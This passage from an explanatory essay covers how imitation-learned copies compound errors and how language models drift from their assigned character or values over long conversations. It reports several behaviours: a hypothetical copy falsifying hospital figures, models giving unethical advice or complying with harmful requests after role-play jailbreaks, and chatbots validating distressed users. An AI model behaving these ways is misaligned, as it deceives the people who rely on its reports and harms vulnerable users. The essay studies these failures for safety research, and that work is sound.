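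The result also assumes that training can produce the demonstrator's policy (realizability) and that the total reward stays bounded as runs get longer, as it does when the only reward is a right-or-wrong mark on a finished proof. If each step can score up to 1, the total can reach H, and the limit on the loss becomes H log|Π| / n, which grows in proportion to the horizon H. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) includes this rate in its summary of known results.

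The size of the policy set must also not grow with the horizon. A copy that follows the same rule at every step meets this condition, but if it learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. When the reward can also reach H, the upper bound becomes quadratic in H again, so Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound and Foster and colleagues' upper bound are consistent.

Learning is slower when the demonstrator doesn't always act the same way. The limit is then proportional to the square root of log(|Π| / δ) / n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings rather than twice as many. In the example with 10,000 recordings, the limit rises from 0.001 to about 0.03. People vary in this way, as the retests on kidney allocation showed.

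Foster and colleagues checked their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the run length and the number of recordings, and the copy's loss didn't grow noticeably with run length. Both were favourable cases, because the copies could represent their demonstrators.

### When no available policy fits

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied a harder case, in which the demonstrator sees more of the situation than the copy does. Behaviour cloning's loss grew strongly with the length of the run, even after the researchers divided it by that length and by the error in predicting single actions. DAgger's loss grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks where the copy could match its demonstrator, so the comparison suggests that the copy's inability to match its demonstrator causes more of the compounding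 than a shortage of recordings does. The hospital copy has this problem because it never hears the hesitation in a doctor's voice.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such growth can happen with unlimited data. Behaviour cloning may pass over a nearly perfect candidate and choose one whose error, on a squared measure of distance between whole runs, is larger by a factor of order H. An example shows how. Suppose one day in 10,000 the administrator writes every note in an unusual format, and developers must choose between two candidates, neither of which is exact:

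- Candidate A makes every decision correctly on ordinary days. On the unusual day, the format surprises it at all 1,000 steps, with a loss of 5 nats each time.
- Candidate B handles the unusual format perfectly. But once on every ordinary day the administrator faces a chance to falsify a figure, and always declines. B falsifies it one time in three.

A's average loss per day is 0.0001 × 1,000 × 5 = 0.5 nats. B's is −ln(2/3), or about 0.41 nats, so training selects B. If days had only 100 steps, A's loss would be 0.05 nats and training would select A. A's harmless quirk of style adds to the loss at every step, so its total grows with the length of the day, while B's dishonesty adds to the loss only once.

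The same thing happens in a more extreme form when a candidate gives zero probability to something the demonstrator did. Its loss is then infinite, and training rejects it however good it is otherwise. A copy that would never use a certain abbreviation could lose to a much worse copy for that reason alone. (Mixing a little of the demonstrator's own policy into each candidate's probabilities removes this problem, if the developer knows those probabilities, as is possible when the demonstrator is another model.)

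Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that avoids the factor of H by comparing candidates on complete runs and limiting how much any one run can count. With enough data, it gets within a constant factor of the best available policy, but it is far too slow to use. Any method that adds up losses step by step incurs the factor of H in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no fast method can eliminate the growth entirely for one simple family of models.

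These are worst cases. In the one behind the step-by-step barrier, the best available policy differs from the demonstrator by only 2^−H, which is still tiny when multiplied by H. The result about ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't have this weakness, so it gives developers a better reason to worry about long runs.

### Continuous actions

These limits all assume that a copy can match the demonstrator exactly at most steps. That is reasonable for a choice between two patients or among a list of tokens, but not for a steering angle or a budget. A copy can get arbitrarily close to the right number and still almost never match it exactly. Its error rate, counted as disagreements, is then 100%, and the square law gives no useful limit.

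*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a small numerical error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under conditions that look very safe. In the problems it studies, the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push fades exponentially. Yet any simple copy has a worst case in which, over H steps, its error when acting is at least about 1.05^H times the error that a good learner could achieve on the demonstrator's own runs, up to a ceiling. At that rate the error doubles about every 14 steps, so an initial error of one millionth would reach 1 after roughly 283 steps if the ceiling allowed it.

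The difficulty is that the copy is learned without knowledge of how the system responds to its actions. For example, a vehicle's distance x from the centre of its lane might halve at each step if nobody steers. In one version of the vehicle, steering adds an input u to the halved distance, and in another it subtracts u. A demonstrator in the first version steers by u = −0.6x, which turns x into −0.1x. In the second version, the same rule turns x into 1.1x, so the vehicle moves 10% further from the centre at every step.

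If the demonstrator never leaves the centre of the lane, the recordings can't show which version the copy is in. Not steering would be safe in both, but Simchowitz and colleagues build their problems so that no copy can match the recorded actions and stay safe in both versions.

The proof covers copies that respond smoothly to the current situation alone, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. More complicated policies can avoid this error growth, and so can ordinary behaviour cloning when the demonstrations are spread widely enough to show how the demonstrator handles small deviations. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the growth in the worst case.

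Robot developers often use action chunking, in which the copy chooses k actions at a time and carries them out without looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that over H steps, error can grow as 2^H in the worst case for a copy that looks at every step, but is limited to about (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that fits the demonstrator well over whole chunks. For 20 steps and chunks of ten, that is a factor of 121 instead of about a million. A copy that picks single actions from an out-of-date view of the situation gets the same reduction, so chunking seems to help because the copy reacts less to its own latest errors.

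Another option is to round each action to one of a fixed list of values. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and small changes in the situation barely change the probabilities of the rounded actions. If the chosen action changes smoothly but these probabilities don't, the error can still grow exponentially.

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so the exponential result doesn't directly apply to them. It is more relevant to robots, and to any copy of the administrator that sets staffing levels or budgets by small continuous adjustments.

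### Copying a demonstrator who slips

So far, the goal has been to match the demonstrator's actual performance. People who want to copy someone's values usually want more, such as the administrator's judgement without the careless entries made at the end of a long shift.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy at most steps but, with probability η at each step, does something else. The copy has to match the good policy but sees only the mixture. If it learns from recordings alone, the number of recordings required grows by a factor of about (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of decisions in a run. With a slip in one decision out of a hundred and runs of 1,000 decisions, that factor is about 23,000, because only about one recording in 23,000 has no slips. After a slip, the recording may show situations the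 good policy would never have reached. With a slip in one decision out of a thousand, the factor is only 2.7.

Asking the same imperfect demonstrator about situations the copy itself reaches reduces the growth to roughly H². The copy can follow its best estimate of the good policy without adding slips, so its runs stay close to the good policy's, and a slip in the demonstrator's answer spoils only that answer. This holds when the developer knows how often slips happen and what they look like. If the developer doesn't know, the method still works for a good policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, as long as slips aren't too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action. Sriraman and colleagues also tested the method on adding 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems. It clearly beat behaviour cloning when the demonstrator was noisy.

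An administrator who fudges a figure every time a bonus is at stake isn't slipping in this sense. Somebody has to decide which of a person's actions are slips and which reflect what the person really values, because the recordings alone aren't enough to tell.

### Human values as an unseen reward

None of these proofs requires the learner to see the reward. Ross and colleagues state their limits for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, and *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification* (Schapire, 2010) also treats the true reward as unknown. Rohatgi and colleagues give the cleanest version, which covers every possible way of scoring a whole run between 0 and 1. If each situation includes a record of everything before it, as in text, the most that the copy's average score can fall below the demonstrator's on any of these scores equals the total variation distance between their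 distributions over whole runs. So if that distance is 0.02, the copy's average score is at most 0.02 lower by any standard, including one that nobody has written down.

Human values can therefore serve as the reward, provided that each step could in principle get a score. An honest entry might get a penalty of 0, a misleading chart 0.3, and a false figure that delays a patient's treatment 1. The limit applies as long as suitable numbers exist, even if nobody works them out or gives them to the copy.

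Ability can be scored the same way, with 0 for a correct rota and 1 for one that leaves a ward without nurses. The copy has the same error rate and horizon in both cases, so the limit on its loss is the same. On this reading, values don't inherently degrade faster than abilities. In the formulas, the two can differ only in how much loss a mistake causes and how well the demonstrator could recover from it.

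Those differences may be large. Suppose an accounting error spoils 30 decisions before a routine check catches it. At an error rate of 0.001, such errors spoil about 29 decisions in a run of 1,000. If the errors are instead false figures that nobody checks, and each later report has to agree with them, the expected loss is 368 decisions, as in the permanent case. But it's easy to find examples of the reverse. A copy can apologise for a callous email, while a badly planned database migration may destroy records for good.

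Recovery from moral mistakes can be harder to learn from a good demonstrator, though, because the better the demonstrator behaves, the fewer examples of recovery the recordings contain. An honest administrator never has to admit to reporting a false figure, so the recordings never show it, just as the planner's recordings never showed Mario stuck against a wall. The copy may learn how to avoid wrongdoing without learning how to stop once it has started. DAgger would fill this gap by having the administrator say what to do when the last three reports contain false figures.

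### Where this reading strains

Values and abilities can degrade by different amounts even when the same limit applies to both. The worst-case score in Rohatgi and colleagues' equation gives full marks to runs that the copy produces too rarely and none to runs it produces too often. Real values and ability tests are unlikely to match that score exactly, and either might be much closer to it than the other. The proofs also don't show whether a copy's mistakes will fall mostly on arithmetic or mostly on honesty.

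Some values can't be judged one step at a time. Whether the administrator treats patients fairly depends on comparing many decisions, and a promise is kept or broken long after it is made. A partial fix is to include the history so far in each situation, so that the whole run can be scored at the last step. But a single early mistake may then ruin the entire score, so u can be as large as the score itself.

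Severity is harder to account for. The formulas assign a loss of 1 to the worst possible step, and if that step is a catastrophe, a step of everyday dishonesty might have a loss of one millionth. Limiting the loss to 0.02 would then allow a great deal of everyday dishonesty, or a 2% chance of the catastrophe.

The proofs don't take motives into account. One administrator may report honest figures out of concern for patients and another because auditors visit every month. If the two make the same decisions, they get the same scores, and a copy of either satisfies the same error limits. Ignoring motives is reasonable while the copy works in the same hospital with the same auditors. The proofs assume that the copy's runs start under the same conditions as the recorded ones and that the world responds in the same way. They cover new situations caused by the copy's own mistakes, but not those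 caused by someone dismissing the auditors or giving the copy more power.

Recoverability can also be hard to determine, because its definition depends on what the demonstrator would do after the copy's mistake. In a racing game, the driver can see that the kart is facing the wrong way and say which way to turn. But the administrator may have no settled answer about how they would act on finding that they had lied to the board for a month, because someone who had done that would already differ from the person the developers chose to copy.

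## Experiments on copies that act on their own output

The proofs set upper limits on how fast errors can grow, but only experiments can show whether real copies come near those limits. In some systems, copies recover from almost all their mistakes, while in others they fail after a change in training that barely affects the training loss. Nearly all of these experiments use simulated robots or language models doing simple tasks, so they measure ability rather than values.

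### Copies that differ by one training step

A neural network learns through many small updates, each based on a random handful of the recordings. Developers can save the network's state after any update as a checkpoint. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy an expert controller for Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot, and compared neighbouring checkpoints. To make the copying as easy as they could, they used 900 recordings of 1,000 steps each, an expert that always took the same action in the same situation, and networks large enough to represent the expert exactly.

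A single update could change the reward for a run by more than half of the maximum, even when the training loss moved by less than 1% of its range. Small changes to a checkpoint, in the directions that ordinary updates take, produced both good and bad walkers. This is probably because the robot is often close to overbalancing, so a tiny change in one action can determine whether it falls and loses the reward from the rest of the run.

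More data didn't help, since the swings continued even when every update used fresh recordings. Block and colleagues traced them to the randomness of the updates. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the swings but slowed training. A much cheaper remedy was to keep a running average of the network's numbers. If θ is the latest version and θ̃ is the average, each update moves the average a small fraction γ of the way towards θ:

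new θ̃ = (1 − γ) × old θ̃ + γ × θ.

On a scale where the expert's reward is 1, averaging reduced the gap in reward between the best and worst checkpoints in the middle half of training from 0.56 to 0.10 for one type of network and from 0.19 to 0.03 for another.

Some tasks are more stable. Copies of a simulated humanoid varied by only about 0.03 without averaging. Even on Walker2d, the swings faded towards the end of training as the updates got smaller, and most of the final copies that trained on all the recordings earned as much reward as the expert. This is consistent with the earlier finding that loss on Walker2d hardly grew with the length of the run. The successful copies hadn't matched the expert's actions exactly, so walking tolerated some copying error, but the training loss was a poor guide to which errors it would tolerate.

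The same study included a small language model trained on simple children's stories. The researchers cut 1,000 stories off at four different points and had checkpoints one update apart finish them, always choosing the most likely next token. Neighbouring checkpoints wrote different endings 89% of the time early in training and 53% of the time late in training. With averaging, the figures were 4.9% and 1.1%. In one story, a boy and his dog both want a ball. At one checkpoint they fight over it until the boy's mother steps in, and at the next the boy suggests sharing.

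These percentages measure how often the output changed, even by one word, and not whether it got worse. Always choosing the most likely token also exaggerates the effect. If fighting and sharing are almost equally likely, a tiny update can change which one is chosen while barely changing the probability of either. A developer who tests one checkpoint of the hospital copy and releases the next could still run into this problem if the released version always takes its most likely action and some of its choices are nearly tied.

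### Acting in chunks and recording recoveries

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, tested two ways to stop errors from compounding in robots. One is action chunking, which means choosing several actions at a time. They first tried it on an artificial system built to be difficult. Every copy fitted the recordings with an error of at most one millionth, whether it predicted one action at a time or sixteen. Copies that took a new observation after every action could still build up large errors, and chunking reduced those errors.

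The next experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool. Copies trained on 100 successful recordings learned to predict the next 4 to 32 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions the arm carried out before the copy received a new observation. They trained three copies for each setting and gave each one 50 attempts. Carrying out slightly more actions between observations raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead made much less difference. The benefit shrank when the arm carried out very long sequences, because 32 actions meant moving for about a second and a half without a new observation.

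Chunking worked on the arm because a separate low-level controller kept steering it towards each commanded position. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such controller.

The other method adds random noise to the expert's actions while the expert controls the robot, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise knocks the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert gets back. On HalfCheetah, with noise in half of the recordings, this did about as well as DAgger, even though no flawed copy had to act during data collection. Fairly strong noise worked best. When the researchers recorded the noisy actions instead of the intended ones, strong noise ruined the copy.

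A hospital could try something similar in a simulation by changing a few of the administrator's decisions before they take effect and recording how the administrator responds. This would supply some of the examples of recovery that an honest administrator's records lack. But noise helps the robot because it pushes the robot in roughly the same directions as the copy's own errors would. Random changes to hospital decisions would produce many misfiled forms but very few month-long deceptions, so someone would have to design the deceptions.

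### The argument that long outputs must fail

Language models are autoregressive, meaning their output becomes part of the text they continue. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that this dooms them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual version of the argument. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 100-token output is entirely correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%.

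A language model trains on text written by people but then has to continue its own text, a mismatch researchers called exposure bias. By 2015, some were already using reinforcement learning to teach models to recover from their own mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a related problem called self-delusion, in which a model treats its earlier output as part of the input and so carries its errors forward. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still calls the inability to roll back an early error the main structural weakness of these models.

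The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* rejects all of this. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Errors also seem to concentrate in a few key tokens that the rest of the output depends on. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is about

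(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others.

Concentrating the errors on a few key tokens helps only if longer outputs don't need proportionately more of those tokens. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% over 100 tokens, but all the errors fall on five key tokens, each wrong 20% of the time. The chance of a correct output is then 0.8^5, or 33%, which is slightly worse than before. If an output of 200 tokens also has only five key tokens, the chance stays at 33%, whereas the original calculation gives 13%.

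Dependence between errors can make a bigger difference. Suppose nine outputs in ten have an error rate of 0.1% per token and the tenth has a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but about 81% of 100-token outputs contain no errors, because most of the errors occur in a tenth of the outputs.

Even if LeCun's assumptions hold, they don't imply a fixed limit on length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is

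H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a 50% success rate, the longest feasible task is 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, 693 with 99.9% and 6,931 with 99.99%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the longest feasible task a hundred times longer. The prediction that long outputs must fail has held up badly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the length of task leading models can finish has grown roughly exponentially, though researchers dispute how well the measurements apply to real work.

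The reply that a copy can correct its own errors is weaker for actions than for text. If a model corrects a sum halfway through an answer, the error does no harm because nobody has used the wrong number. But if the hospital copy reports a false waiting time and corrects it a week later, someone may already have closed a ward because of the false figure.

### Models that make more errors after seeing their own

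Sinha and colleagues then tested whether error rates stay constant. They chose a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total, and replied with only the new total.

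Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones. The models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when the researchers tested these tasks separately, so the difficulty lay in combining them while keeping track of the total.

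Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Each turn's score depends only on the change from the last total the model reported, so a wrong total doesn't by itself make later answers count as wrong. If the model wrongly reported 57 and the next word is worth −19, 38 counts as correct.

The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. It fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

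The result is unlikely to come from models noticing the planted errors and restoring the true total, although this scoring would also mark that down. Without written reasoning, even much larger models couldn't reliably add more than about six values in a single turn, so the tested models could hardly have recomputed the total of a hundred.

Larger size fixed the problem with length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the planted error rate rose. This makes sense if self-conditioning comes from the same skill that lets a model pick up a pattern from examples, because a larger model is better at continuing patterns, including those that contain mistakes.

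Reasoning before each answer did fix the problem, at least for the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made these models favor correct answers over likely continuations. The models' written reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, and the researchers removed each turn's reasoning from the conversation before the next turn, so past mistakes had fewer ways to influence the new answer.

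Simpler forms of reasoning weren't enough. Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still got worse after planted errors. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled the available context, and some Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

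Limiting a Gemma3 model's context to its most recent turns helped more. The smaller the window, the longer the model kept going. But this works because the latest total contains all the information needed from earlier turns, which is true of few tasks.

Sinha and colleagues say that these results describe the models they tested and that further training could change them. They also looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents. They estimated that it appeared in 48% of the failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in a test of general assistance. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors, because the researchers judged the cases by hand and because an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it still has the fault that caused the first one, whether or not it can see the earlier mistake.

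Other work suggests that whether a model corrects a mistake depends on whom the mistake is attributed to. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) discusses experiments in which models reliably fixed an error attributed to someone else but missed the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had often missed mistakes they were able to find. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that one mistake may lead to another because the model registers that its earlier output was wrong and then continues as though its task were to produce more wrong output.

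Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because there are no errors to react to until the first one happens. It changes what follows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If the error rate with a clean history is q, and each earlier error adds c to the chance of another, the chance of an error at step t is roughly

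q × (1 + c)^(t − 1).

If the hospital copy, with q = 0.001, has c = 0.005, each mistake raises the chance of error on every later decision by half a percentage point. Over 1,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes is then about 29, compared with 1 if c were 0, and the last decision has a 15% chance of being wrong. The formula is a rough approximation, and that paper does not fit c to data. It does show that an effect too small to notice after one mistake can cause most of the mistakes in a long run.

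### What a matching test of values would plant

All of these experiments measure performance or correctness, or check whether two outputs differ. To test values in the same way, researchers could give a model the administrator's job, replace its first 100 decisions with artificial ones, and vary the share that are dishonest. They could then measure how often the model falsifies a figure at decision 101.

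That last decision would have to be independent of the earlier ones. If the new figure must agree with an old false one, the test measures willingness to cover up a lie, which should be tested separately. The model should also have to act rather than say what someone ought to do, since models sometimes take actions they have judged wrong.

The comparison histories matter as much as the dishonest one. An honest history of the same length would show how much of any decline comes from length alone. A history of innocent arithmetic slips would show whether careless errors also make the model less honest, and the dishonest history could show whether lying worsens its arithmetic. Researchers could also attribute the same false figures to a previous administrator, to see whether the model reacts differently when the lies aren't its own. Scoring both honesty and arithmetic after each history would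 give a fairly direct comparison of how fast values and abilities degrade.

Such a test needs scenarios that give the model some temptation to falsify figures, because an effect is harder to detect when falsification is rare. If a model with a clean record falsifies one figure in a thousand, a conventional test would need about 23,500 runs with a clean record and as many with planted lies to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If the starting rate is 5%, about 430 runs of each kind are enough.

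A copy's own lapses may make further lapses more likely, because a language model that has learned from many writers can treat a lie in the text as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model's predictions give 99% weight to an honest administrator, who falsifies a figure at one opportunity in a thousand, and 1% to a dishonest one, who does so at one in five. At first, the predicted chance of a false figure is about 0.3%. After one false figure, the weight on the dishonest administrator rises to 67%, and the predicted chance of another false figure rises to 13%. Ten honest decisions in a row would lower that chance only to about 4%. These are reasonable predictions of what this writer will do next, but if a copy that is supposed to be honest acts on them, a single lapse causes a serious failure.

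Training that strongly favours one character, or reasoning before each decision, might make the effect much smaller. But the method that protected the running totals may work less well for honesty. A model can ignore its earlier answers and still add the next number correctly, but an administrator who has reported a false figure needs to remember it to correct it. A copy that can see only its last few decisions may behave honestly from then on and still leave the false figure uncorrected.

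## Persona and value drift in long conversations

A copy can also change during a long conversation without making a mistake first. Developers usually assign a chatbot its role in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, and assume the chatbot will still follow it hours later. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by having two chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Two popular models at the time, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

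Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to new messages is unavailable to the instructions. If all tokens got equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would have half of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and 2.5% after 7,800. Real models don't weight tokens equally, but they found that attention to the instructions still decays over long exchanges. Their remedy, split-softmax, guarantees the system prompt a minimum share.

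Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, other language models rated the student's symptoms on a standard 18-item questionnaire. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35–38%, and a short reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22–27%. A correction aimed at the particular behaviour that had drifted reduced it by 87%, but no method eliminated it.

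Each of these messages applied only to the student's next reply, so fading attention alone doesn't explain why a specific correction worked so much better than the whole description. The comparison is biased toward the correction, though, because the model that wrote it could see the scores on the same 18 items the researchers used to measure drift. Leins and colleagues also discuss a different cause, which is that training rewards agreeable, socially expected replies and so may pull a model away from a character who is distracted and forgetful.

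### The Assistant Axis

A character that comes from training might be sturdier than a role in a prompt, since there is no instruction to lose sight of. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the Assistant character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured drift inside the network, using its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They worked out what to measure in four steps:

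1. Have the model play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, ask it 240 questions under five versions of the instructions.
2. Discard the answers in which the model didn't take on the role, and average the activations over the rest.
3. Average the activations in the same way while the model answers as itself.
4. Subtract the average for the roles from the average for the default Assistant.

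The result is a direction in activation space, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how Assistant-like the model's internal state was. When Lu and colleagues looked only for the direction along which the roles differed most, they found a similar one, with bards and ghosts near one end and reviewers and consultants near the other. Moving a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked about its origins, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

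To study drift, the researchers had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

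The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. The movement was also reversible. In one conversation, Qwen began giving unethical advice after the user told it to play a broker of insider trading tips. Ordinary how-to questions then brought it back towards the Assistant, and when the user later asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

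Distance from the Assistant matters for values only if it changes what the model is willing to do. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models adopt various roles in one exchange, then asked them harmful questions in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the models tended to comply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The link is only moderate because distance doesn't show which character the model has moved towards. For example, a demon complies more often than an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

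Some individual conversations went very badly. One user's family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the danger, so the cases don't show how often such responses occur.

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations at one layer of the network, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

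h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, a reply at position 3 moves up to 5 and a reply at position 7 stays where it is. Capping at several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training by assigning it a character) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings using those same tests, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose much of its restraint while keeping the tested abilities, and can regain some of that restraint without losing them.

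### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found drift in coding, where Lu and colleagues had seen little. The main *CONTEXTECHO* transcript came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in the session, Ding and colleagues copied the context, asked a model a short unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and layout.

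A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard Assistant. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. On five questions about the model's own relationship to coding, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, the largest among models tested at all 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. In a typical case, after the filler, a model answered that it had no favourite programming language, but after the real session it chose Python.

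Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues, whose conversations stopped at 15 turns, because Ding and colleagues found that drift appeared early and didn't build up. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and the gap narrowed slightly in the later parts of the sessions. Their standard test gave the model a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, or around 5,000 words, so it couldn't show what happens as the context grows, but the pattern was the same when they used the untruncated text.

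The studies also differ in who wrote the transcripts. Lu's models were reading their own earlier replies, whereas Ding's were mostly reading Claude's, and a language model that continues someone else's text may pick up the writer's manner. On the same target model, sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Ding and colleagues haven't tested how far all 23 models drift in sessions of their own. The particular history seems to matter less than who wrote it, since shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about as much effect as the original.

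The choice of measure probably explains most of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues measured the model's internal state while it answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal, which resembles the messages that moved Lu's models away from the Assistant. A model could easily stay in character while fixing a bug and then answer a personal question less cautiously than it would have in a new chat. The two measures may not track the same thing, because Ding and colleagues couldn't reproduce their behavioural scores by steering a model along one such axis.

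A preference for Python may also have little to do with values. The scoring treats any expressed preference, even a harmless one, as a departure from the Assistant. Ding and colleagues did find some practical effects. When they asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the four Anthropic models they first studied often broke the rule after a real session, and several other companies' models wrote far more than they had after filler. But real sessions didn't make models worse at continuing the same coding task with their tools. If anything, the models did better, apparently because the transcript contained the relevant files and error messages.

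A short exchange of about 78 tokens brought the scores back close to the maximum in nearly all the models. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, so it more or less told the model which answers the judge would score highly. On other formatting tasks, a placebo exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

Ding and colleagues collected these transcripts from real people, whereas the other experiments used simulated users. The 57 sessions came from 29 donors and contained 12,210 user turns. Most were software work, and a few were research or writing. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all of them, the average gap was only 0.165 according to the main judge, and five judges disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. The judges agreed more on how to rank the models by drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting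 Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which is about drift caused by further training, Kaplan (2026) complains that most drift studies report scores from an AI judge without analysing the errors, and the disagreement between Ding's judges shows why that analysis matters.

Not all newer models are steadier. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The donated sessions can't show whether real people cause the stronger drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations, because the donors were using the models for work.

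### Whether drift settles

If drift grew with every turn, any tolerance would eventually run out. It could also level off, and a simple formula shows how. Let d be the model's distance from its original character, let p be the push away from that character on each turn, and let k be the share of the existing distance that disappears before the next turn. Then

new d = (1 − k) × old d + p,

and the distance settles at p / k. With p = 2 and k = 0.2, it never exceeds 10, however long the conversation lasts. With k = 0, it reaches 200 after 100 turns. A reminder that raises k to 0.4 would lower the settling point to 5.

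The evidence mostly suggests that drift settles. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from a reference in text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and found that the divergence levelled off. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the level at which it settled. The early, steady gaps in Ding's coding sessions also fit this pattern, as does Lu's finding that a reply's position depends mainly on the latest message. In the formula, k would be large in both cases, so drift would settle quickly and the effects of earlier pushes would fade quickly.

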